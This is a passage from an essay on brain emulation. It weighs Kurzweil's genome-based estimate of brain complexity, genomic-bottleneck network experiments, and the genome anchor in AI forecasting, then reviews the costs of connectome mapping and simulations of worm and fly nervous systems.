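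The neurologist Steven Novella raised an objection that is harder to answer. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, he argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, binocular depth perception needs experience of seeing with both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. So the brain's basic organisation, as well as its memories, depends partly on information from outside the genome.

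Some of the input comes from the nervous system itself. Penn and colleagues (1998), whom Kurzweil cites in the book, studied how spontaneous activity in the eyes shapes their connections to the brain before vision begins. This activity does not describe the outside world. But light, speech and gravity are external inputs, and anyone who built an artificial brain from a short program would have to supply something similar. Novella seems right that the genome alone does not limit the design of a mature brain, though it still limits the brain's design before those inputs arrive.

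### How much the repeated modules save

Kurzweil's second argument was that the brain is built from repeated modules. He said the cerebellum contains a module of four types of neuron, repeated about ten billion times with random variations, and that its design takes only a few tens of thousands of bytes to describe. The cortex has a more complicated module, repeated about a billion times.

A description can be much shorter when the thing it describes repeats. An instruction to repeat something ten billion times needs only about 33 bits for the number, because 2^33 is nearly ten billion.

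The cerebellum cannot have ten billion modules that each contain a Purkinje cell, because it has only tens of millions of these large neurons. A billion modules in the cortex would have only about 16 neurons each. Neither problem weakens the argument about description length, since specifying a smaller number of repetitions takes slightly fewer bits.

Novella accepted that the brain contains repeated patterns but denied that they are "simply repeated". Each copy connects to other brain regions and to the body in its own way, and those connections matter. He thought Kurzweil's description fit the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that corresponds to the visual field. But nobody knows how connections in the regions responsible for abstract thought and planning represent even a single word. Novella mostly sided with Myers, though he found him too harsh.

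His criticism is strongest against the idea that understanding one module would explain the cortex, and weaker against the limit on innate design. If the copies differ before learning, the differences must come from inherited rules, chance or conditions in the womb. Differences that come from experience are part of what the brain has learned, and we can't tell how complicated they are from the number of modules.

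*Lost in translation*, a paper on variation between brains, compares the roughly 6 × 10^9 bits in the whole genome with the at least 10^14 bits in the brain's wiring before birth, and infers that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be identical in different people. The inference is sound for wiring too irregular to follow from a rule. But a short rule can produce the same large structure every time, so the gap in information does not by itself show how much people's brains differ.

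### What a short description leaves open

Even if Kurzweil was right that 50 million bytes are enough to describe the brain's innate design, building a brain from that description could take an enormous amount of computing. The formula for the Mandelbrot set fits on one line, but a picture of the set with a billion points may require repeating the formula a thousand times at each point, or 10^12 times in all. Simulating a brain's individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s, according to the table in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Nine months of development at that speed would take about 2 × 10^50 operations. An embryo starts as one cell, so the true total would be lower, but even a billionth of that number is far beyond any computer.

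Even a short program can be extremely hard to find, and we cannot tell from the length of the genome how long the search will take. Fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, so there are 2^(400 million) possible programs of that length, as ewjordan jokingly pointed out. That number has about 120 million digits. Engineers do not search blindly, and neither did evolution, which kept what worked and changed it a little at a time.

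A brain also gains information by learning. Kurzweil estimated that an adult brain holds about a billion times as much information as the genome, though the figure depends on how much each synapse stores. Artificial networks show a similar gap between design and learned content. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that can reproduce a small version of the language model GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code. The model has 124 million adjustable numbers, with values learned from billions of words of text. The code also relies on PyTorch, a software library many times longer, so here too the length of the design depends on what the machine already provides.

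A short description can also be hard to understand. Biologists have had nearly the whole text of the human genome since 2003 and still cannot work out a brain's organisation from it. Kurzweil himself said in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that scientists had most of the genome data but not the reverse-engineering needed to explain how it works. Novella added that decoding the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as decoding the first, whereas each advance in understanding the brain reveals further complexity. Kurzweil needed to show that the brain's principles would become clear by a particular date, which he cannot do with only a limit on the number of bytes.

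### Networks that grow from a smaller code

Neuroscientists have since studied the gap between genome and brain, which Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory named the genomic bottleneck. He was interested in behaviour that animals perform with little or no learning, such as spiders building webs. An animal's genome must somehow specify circuits good enough for this behaviour, even when it cannot list their connections.

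*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the human genome with that of the worm *C. elegans*, which is large enough to list every connection between the worm's 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection has 302², or about 90,000, entries. The worm's genome can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, enough to store the table some two thousand times at one bit per entry. The human genome holds around 10^9 bits by the paper's rough count, while a list of the connections in the cortex would take at least 10^15. The human genome must therefore use rules to specify the connections, and those rules must take 10^5 to 10^6 times fewer bits than the list.

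Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether such rules could produce a network that works immediately. They used two artificial networks. The larger one corresponds to the brain and performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one corresponds to the genome. Each neuron in the larger network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing neurons recognise each other. The smaller network uses the labels of any two neurons to calculate how strongly they should connect, rather than storing a list of connections.

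In each round of training, the researchers first trained the larger network on the task for a few steps, then trained the smaller network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. The smaller network had too few adjustable numbers to copy them all, so it could only approximate them with general rules. The larger network started the next round with these approximate strengths. After many rounds, the researchers measured how well the larger network performed with the generated connections and no further training.

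| Task | Connections in the larger network | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths in the digit network, its accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is what random guessing would score on either task. The smaller network had therefore captured where the strong and weak connections belonged, as well as how many of each there should be.

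The compressed networks had no general advantage in learning. On the photographs, they started ahead but improved at the same rate as networks that started from random connections. A code for digits somewhat slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A code for photographs was more useful. When the researchers used it to generate only the first two layers of a network for reading house numbers, the network learned faster than one with the same layers copied directly.

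These experiments show that large networks can work well even when a much smaller code specifies their connections. That supports the part of Kurzweil's argument that critics found hardest to believe. But the cortex would need compression by a factor of 100,000 or more, while the experiments reached 1,000 at most, and accuracy had already dropped by then. Sorting small pictures into ten categories is also simple compared with what a newborn animal can do. And the code's measured size includes only the smaller network, not the software that reads it and builds the larger one.

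*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a later version of the codes that stores a range of probable strengths for each connection and draws the actual value at random. Genetically identical animals would then have brains that are similar but differ in detail, as they do in nature.

The complexity of a network's connections can also be a poor guide to the complexity of its task. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared networks trained directly with networks generated from a small code, on two tasks that require short-term memory. Both kinds performed equally well, but the generated connections followed far simpler patterns. Within each module, direct training produced less compressible connections for the easier task than for the harder one. A trained network, or perhaps a brain, can therefore contain far more bits of detail than its task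 requires.

### Whether cells are part of the code

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney proposed a description of the relationship between genome and body that partly supports both Myers and Kurzweil. They reject the term "blueprint" because no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body. They also find "program" misleading, because the genome contains no orderly list of steps. "Recipe" is closer, since a cook relies on chemistry that isn't written in the recipe, but the comparison is too vague to calculate with.

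Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a type of neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input, such as a picture of a horse, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder expands the list into a picture again. The numbers together determine what the decoder produces, but individual numbers do not stand for separate features such as legs or ears. In some versions the code describes a range of possibilities, so the decoder can draw many different horses. In their comparison, evolution is the encoder and the growth of an embryo is the decoder.

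An autoencoder's code may contain a hundred numbers while its decoder contains millions, so the length of the code alone is a poor guide to how complex the pictures are. An embryo, however, builds its own decoder as it grows, mostly from proteins that the genome specifies, so the count of base pairs already includes much of the decoder's information. If that information came from outside the genome, Myers would be right that the genome's size proves almost nothing.

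The genome does not specify the starting cell or the physical behaviour of its materials. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question how much that self-organising behaviour contributes. The answer would show how large the extra term c is in the formula for description length. I think it probably adds little information specific to brains, because the same physics and much the same cell machinery also build livers and oak trees. This is a reason to take Kurzweil's limit seriously as a rough estimate, though it does not prove the limit.

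### The genome as a yardstick for AI

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the genome to help forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She made several estimates of the computing required, each based on a different biological comparison, and weighted them. She gave the estimate based on the genome, called the genome anchor, a weight of 10 percent.

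The genome anchor assumes that the AI model has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. It also assumes that the model does about as much computing per second as a brain. Training then takes

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The number of training examples needed rises with the number of parameters. Each example is very long, because evolution can select among genomes only after animals have lived long enough to reproduce or fail to. So even a model with relatively few parameters needs around 10^33 operations to train.

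Cotra used the length of the raw genome. Counting only the 8 percent or so that natural selection preserves would cut the number of parameters about twelvefold and the training roughly tenfold, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. It matters more what a byte of DNA is compared with. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, about 2,000 numbers in the smaller network generated 600,000 connections in the larger one, and the genome corresponds to the 2,000. A language model's parameters are more like the connections, since they hold what the model has learned. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters therefore do not conflict with an estimate of 750 million for a genome-like code.

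The training estimate has held up less well. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, some 300 million times fewer than the genome anchor requires, and language models already match skilled people at much of programming and mathematics. Developers train these models on text that people have written, with feedback on every word, whereas each result in evolution took a lifetime. The genome anchor therefore probably overstates the computing needed for abilities that a model can learn this way.

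## How much information an adult brain holds and what it costs to map

Copying a particular brain requires measuring that brain, because the genome does not contain the changes that chance and experience make to it. Genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and genetically identical flies keep individual habits for days, such as a preference for turning left.

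One way to estimate how much there is to measure is to write the wiring out as a list. Naming one of 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is a little more than 10^11. If the list goes through the neurons in order and names the receiving neuron at each of 10^14 synapses, its length is

10^14 × 37 ≈ 4 × 10^15 bits.

This is about 500 terabytes, or ten million times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes for the compressed genome. A more efficient list would be about a quarter shorter, because about half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from its own neighbourhood, and picking one neuron out of the nearest million takes only 20 bits. But the list would be ten times longer if the brain has 10^15 synapses, and it leaves out how strong each synapse is. These corrections are small compared with a factor of ten million.

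### What estimates of memory measure

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) made a far lower estimate in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took tests that could detect faint memories, such as picking out which of several pictures they had seen. After subtracting what people could have guessed, he found they retained roughly two bits per second of study, whatever the material. Seventy years of waking life last about 1.5 billion seconds. Allowing for forgetting, he arrived at about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

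Landauer measured what people can show they have learned. His total leaves out most of the information needed to ride a bicycle or recognise a voice. It also depends on a great deal of earlier knowledge, since a new sentence adds only a few bits to the memory of someone who already knows the language.

Kurzweil's 10^13 bits of "functional memory" is an estimate of the storage a program would need to hold what a person knows. He began with studies suggesting that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in one field. He assumed that this was 1 percent of everything the expert knows, and that each chunk takes a million bits:

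10^5 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^13.

The figure of a million bits per chunk came from his experience building pattern-recognition programs. At 1,000 bits per chunk, enough for a sentence or two of plain text, the same method gives 10^10 bits, only ten times Landauer's figure.

For a copy at the level of individual connections, Kurzweil allowed 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections, or 10^18 bits in total, to cover the wiring pattern and chemical concentrations. The 10^4 figure was also a guess, and it is high compared with what researchers have since measured.

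Bartol and colleagues based their estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse on images of a small piece of rat hippocampus. They looked for pairs of synapses that the same axon formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had received the same spikes, so any difference in their sizes indicates how precisely the brain controls size. Paired synapses typically differed by about 8 percent, whereas synapses in general varied about 60-fold. At that precision, the range includes about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. The total for the whole brain is 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits, assuming that synapses elsewhere are as precise and that size is a good guide to strength.

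| Estimate | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 1986 | 10^9 | What people can show in tests that they have learned |
| Kurzweil, functional memory | 10^13 | Storage a program would need for a person's knowledge |
| Synapse sizes | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 | How much the strengths of all synapses could store |
| List of connections | 4 × 10^15 | Which neurons connect to which |
| Kurzweil, connection level | 10^18 | Wiring and local chemistry, at an assumed 10^4 bits per connection |
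| Microscope images | About 2 × 10^22 | Raw pictures of a whole brain at 10 nanometres |

Landauer's figure is at least 500,000 times smaller than the one from synapse sizes, but both could be right. Synapse sizes set a capacity, and the brain may use much of it for skills and perception or store each memory in many synapses at once. Even if the smaller figure is right, a scanner would have to record every synapse to copy a brain, because nobody knows which ones hold a given memory.

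The last row of the table shows that a microscope collects far more data than a map of the brain's connections requires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). The images would be about five million times the size of the list of connections, because the microscope also records the inside of every cell.

### From tissue to a wiring map

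Mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain. Researchers treat it with chemicals that preserve its structure, then remove it and stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible in an electron microscope. They cut the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. The images must be sharp because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres.

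Software aligns the pictures and follows each neuron from one section to the next. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a method used at Google that starts from a single pixel and finds all the others belonging to the same cell. The software may split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. A one-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick, so even if mistakes are very rare in any one section, there is likely to be one somewhere along the axon.

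People then look for these mistakes and correct them by hand, which researchers call proofreading. Correcting a single pyramidal neuron from a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, even when the proofreader follows only the nearby part of its axon. In projects that use electron microscopes on mammals, proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost.

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a much cheaper light microscope. Light normally blurs details smaller than about 250 nanometres, so researchers enlarge the tissue by embedding it in a gel that swells in water and pulls it apart evenly. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse tissue about 16-fold and resolved details of about 20 nanometres within each image plane and about 50 between planes. They traced its neurons about as accurately as electron microscopists do. Antibodies can also label particular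 molecules in expanded tissue, providing information that electron micrographs contain little of, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits.

Protein barcodes are meant to reduce the proofreading. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Coloured antibodies reveal the combination. If a section is missing or damaged, software can match the pieces of a neuron on either side by their barcodes. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

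Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*, a catalogue page for the method, lists more than 100,000 distinguishable combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so with 100,000 barcodes, about 700 neurons would share each barcode. That may be tolerable, because most of those neurons would be too far apart to confuse. The test covered only about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

### Forty years of maps

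John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They spent about 15 years tracing its neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They combined sections from several worms, so the map was not a copy of any one animal.

| Map | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Labour or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | 5,000 | About $16,500 per neuron |
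| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,000 | – | – |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | 140,000 | – | – |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons proofread at release |
| Mouse cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | 120,000 | 523 million | $100 million project; about 1,700 axons proofread |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | 160,000 | – | – |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million | 44 person-years |
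| Larval zebrafish, brain | Draft | 140,000 | – | About 35 person-years |

The map of the male fly's central nervous system contains more neurons than any other complete map so far. MRC LMB's announcement, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, puts the labour at 44 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. So does the female map that Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reported in June.

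The next complete map is likely to be of a zebrafish brain, and it would be the first of a whole vertebrate brain. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia that also led the male fly project, expected its zebrafish map to take about 35 person-years of proofreading, again about half an hour per neuron. The team recorded the fish's brain activity before mapping its wiring, and a preliminary version of the map was available by September 2026. Harvard has released images of another whole zebrafish larva, which has 187,053 cell bodies in its brain, spinal cord and nearby clusters of neurons.

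Mammal brains are much harder to map. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is 0.2 percent of the animal's brain, and The New York Times (2025) described the project behind it as a $100 million effort. The software found 120,000 neurons, but people have proofread fewer than 2 percent of them. Proofreading the first 1,500 or so took more than a million manual corrections, according to E11 Bio (2025).

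Two American projects have since set out to map pieces ten times as large, each about 2 percent of the brain. One, led by Harvard, had a $33 million budget from the US National Institutes of Health. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that this funding ended in 2025, though the work seems to have continued. For the other project, the Allen Institute plans to run two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, for five years.

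Across these projects the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm, in 2025 dollars, to about $100 for larval zebrafish. This trend can mislead when applied to larger brains, because it comes from very small brains with small neurons. Brain volume per neuron is about 22 times as large in a mouse as in a fly, and about 43 times as large in a human as in a fly. All that extra tissue must be imaged, and longer axons give the software more chances to make mistakes.

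### $100 million or $20 billion for a mouse

In 2023 the British research charity Wellcome published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. The plan's summary page, *Scaling up connectomics*, proposes a target of 10 to 15 years and says that proofreading might take 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, quotes the report's estimates of $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years for the whole project. E11 Bio's 2024 adaptation of the figures adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically.

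The imaging estimate is easy to check. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at a resolution of 10 nanometres. A 91-beam microscope records about 200 million voxels per second, allowing for downtime, so 20 such microscopes would take about four years. The proofreading cost is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues, who worked with Schons, cite the same Wellcome report for a cost of "upwards of $1 billion", which is true but misleading for a range of $7 billion to $21 billion.

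Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces neurons and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne estimate that the cost could fall to about $30 million in the near future, but they have helped develop and promote the barcode method, so they have an interest in its success.

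Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would cost $1.43 per neuron, one-seventieth of the zebrafish figure. Imaging would have to become much faster to make that possible. Tavakoli and colleagues scanned a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, so one microscope like theirs would need about 370 years for a mouse brain. Glaser and colleagues (2024) built a light microscope that records 946 million voxels per second and costs no more than about $250,000. At 10 nanometres per voxel, four of these could scan the brain in a little over four years, but each additional colour would take as long again. In their own experiments, Glaser and colleagues expanded the brain much less and could not resolve synapses. Nobody has yet shown that a whole brain can be scanned at that speed in enough detail to resolve them.

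Proofreading would also have to become far cheaper. According to Schons, PATHFINDER allows about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue to be proofread per hour. If this means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, compared with 100,000 before. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading, the work would cost $74 million, leaving $26 million for everything else. At the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year implied by Wellcome's figures, it would cost $260 million to $780 million. The lower estimate therefore depends either on cheap labour or on barcodes removing most of the remaining work. PATHFINDER's results also come from high-quality electron microscope images, not expanded tissue.

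The barcodes would have to reach nearly every neuron, but the best viruses delivered through the bloodstream reach 5 to 20 percent of cells. The sections would also have to fit back together. E11 Bio says that nobody has traced neurons through even one cubic millimetre of sliced tissue, and a mouse brain contains about 500. Expanding the brain 20-fold in each direction would turn its half cubic centimetre of tissue into four litres of gel, all of which would have to be kept in order.

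Schons's figure seems to be a target for combining methods that have each worked on small samples, while Wellcome's is closer to a price for technology that existed in 2023. Costs could fall far below Wellcome's estimate and still be several times higher than Schons expects.

### Scaling to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Multiplying the mouse estimates by these ratios puts the cost of mapping a human brain at $120 billion to $240 billion using Schons's estimate, and roughly $9 trillion to $50 trillion using Wellcome's. At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, it would cost $8.6 trillion.

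*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, uses a budget of $100 billion for mapping a human brain, or $1.16 per neuron. It projects from the historical trend that the cost will reach about $1 per neuron by 2030. That projection deserves little confidence, because it extrapolates from a worm, a fly and a fish to the human brain, whose neurons are far larger.

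Electron microscopes alone could not image a human brain in a reasonable time. At 200 million voxels per second, one microscope would take about 190,000 years to image the brain's 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, so finishing in a decade would take 19,000 microscopes. Storage looks less difficult. The raw images would fill at least an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate at 16 zettabytes. But existing software can compress such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would leave 16 to 22 exabytes. A few very large data centres could hold that much.

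A coarser map could be made much sooner. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of Asian and Pacific laboratories, is preparing to image a whole human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres. Its equipment has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute, fast enough to cover the brain in a little over two years. The map would show where cells are and where long bundles of axons run, but not the individual synapses needed to copy someone's memories.

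The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is the cubic millimetre of cortex from 2024, about 0.00007 percent of the whole. It came from a patient having epilepsy surgery. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse map, told The New York Times that the human brain "feels like outside the range of what is possible". Protein barcoding, the method that could save the most money in mice, is also the hardest to use on people, because neurons can make the barcodes only while they are alive. A person who wanted an inexpensive map would have to let doctors infect nearly all their brain cells with engineered viruses before death.

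## Turning a wiring map into a working model

To run a connectome, or wiring map, as a model, researchers have to supply many numbers that the microscope did not measure. The difficulty is easiest to see in the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, because both have complete wiring maps and nervous systems small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The strength of a connection is only partly visible. More or larger synapses usually make a connection stronger, but its effect also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors, which electron micrographs barely show. The images also don't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. For the fly, software predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and modellers use the transmitter to infer whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory.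 Many maps also miss some electrical synapses, which are hard to see.

A map also does not show how a cell responds to its inputs, which depends on the cell's ion channels. Even in the worm, researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a small subset of these channels, so modellers borrow values from similar channels in other animals.

Neuropeptides and other chemical signals that drift between cells do not follow the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues count more than 300 neuropeptides in the worm, about as many as it has neurons, and around 150 receptors of the kind that detect them. A map also shows the wiring at only one moment. It does not contain the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear, so a model built only from the map cannot learn.

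### Why recordings alone are not enough

Researchers can try to fill these gaps by recording a living brain and adjusting a model until its activity matches, but different circuits can produce the same activity. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) gives small examples. In one, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly and also excites neuron 3, which inhibits neuron 2. Recording only neurons 1 and 2 shows the combined effect, and circuits with different unrecorded neurons can produce nearly the same effect. Even a neuron's brief pause after firing can be hard to distinguish from the influence of an unrecorded neuron.

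A wiring map narrows down how a network could behave, but it doesn't always determine how it does behave. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar trained one artificial network to reproduce the activity of another that had the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The shared connections were often not enough to make the networks behave alike, although recording a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity.

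A model of mouse cortex shows the same problem with real data. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes ten versions of the model trained without requiring realistic synaptic strengths. These versions matched the recorded firing about as well as the realistic ones, with similarity scores of 0.70 and 0.73 for peak firing rates, but had different patterns of strong and weak connections.

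Stimulating neurons gives better evidence about causes than recording alone. If two neurons become active together, one may be driving the other, or a third, unseen neuron may be driving both. If an experimenter makes one neuron fire at a chosen moment and the other responds, the first must be influencing the second, directly or through other cells. Researchers usually do this with optogenetics, which gives neurons a protein that lets light switch them on or off.

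In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this method on 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals did not travel as models based on anatomy predicted. The researchers tested mutant worms and traced part of the difference to signals released outside synapses. So even a perfect map of the worm's synapses would give some wrong predictions.

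Testing every pair of neurons is impractical in a brain as large as a fly's, whose 140,000 neurons make about 20 billion ordered pairs. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the wiring map to choose which neurons to stimulate. Its analysis suggests that small, fairly independent groups of neurons account for most of the fly brain's dynamics, which would make the task much smaller. Researchers still have to confirm this by stimulating neurons in real flies.

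Nobody has yet recorded the individual spikes of even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The closest attempts cover about half the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain. They use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when activity raises their calcium level. It typically takes 1 to 30 images per second, too slow to separate individual spikes in many neurons. Voltage imaging is faster. One group used it to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times per second, but these made up at most a third of the brain of a single zebrafish.

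### Forty years with the worm's map

The volunteer project OpenWorm began building a complete digital worm in 2011, 25 years after the first connectome. It simulates the worm from its ion channels up to its body, which can perform basic locomotion in fluid. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the muscles, but no sensory signals returned to the neurons. The developers still hoped to reproduce the worm's navigation by smell and temperature and its ability to learn.

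BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, using 14 types of ion channel and dividing each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and derived settings for the rest from neurons with similar functions. They then used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. When they connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles, the simulated worm moved towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

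This is an impressive combination of parts, but it covers one behaviour with fewer than half the neurons. The match to calcium recordings is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program set the synapses to produce that match, and many other settings might have produced it too.

A harder test is to stimulate the model as Randi and colleagues stimulated real worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. Its developers activated the simulated neurons one at a time and mapped the responses to compare them with those measured in real worms. With no stimulus, the network settled into a state that favoured moving forward.

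Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring map. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated from how accuracy improved with more data that predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

Worm models still leave out important biology. None of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, even though Randi's experiments suggest that neuropeptides carry some of the fast signals between neurons. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much those differences matter to a simulation. Real worms also sleep, remember which odours came with food, and change how they search when food disappears, and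 no model yet does all three.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has several hundred times as many neurons, yet a very simple model of its brain has worked surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with connections from the wiring map of a female fly. Every neuron is a point neuron of the same kind, known as leaky integrate-and-fire because the voltage leaks back towards its resting value between inputs:

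dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 milliseconds.

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its recent input, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. When a spike arrives through a connection with n synapses, the program adds n × 0.275 millivolts to g, or subtracts it if the connection is inhibitory. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers took every setting from earlier work except the 0.275, the model's only free parameter.

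The researchers first activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The researchers then compared the model with living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron and recorded whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. Overall, 95 percent of the predictions were correct, but always predicting no extension would have scored 87 percent, because only 14 types caused it. The ten correct positive predictions are therefore better evidence than the overall score.

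Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without the large test, the figure was 84 percent.

The most convincing result concerned a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt. The model predicted that they would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to concentrated sugar. Both predictions were correct. The researchers did not know the answer in advance, which makes a lucky fit much less likely.

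The model's failures also point to what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which lets the neurons downstream fire. In the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also misjudged a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that the cells rely on chemical signals the model omits.

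Feeding and antennal grooming, the two behaviours in the study, are also favourable cases, because both are short responses to a stimulus and researchers already knew which sensory neurons start them and which output neurons carry them out. The results provide good evidence that wiring determines much of such a response, but little evidence about behaviour that depends on memory, hunger or sleep.

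### Fitting the visual system to a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing numbers by training a model of the part of the visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown settings, compared with well over a million without the connectome. They then adjusted these settings until the network could estimate how things were moving in scenes from an animated film.

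The researchers used no recordings of neural activity to build the model, so they could test it against existing ones. They trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that did the task best. When they tested whether each type of neuron responds more to light or to darkness, the median prediction was right for all 32 types with a known answer. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons respond to motion in particular directions, and its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

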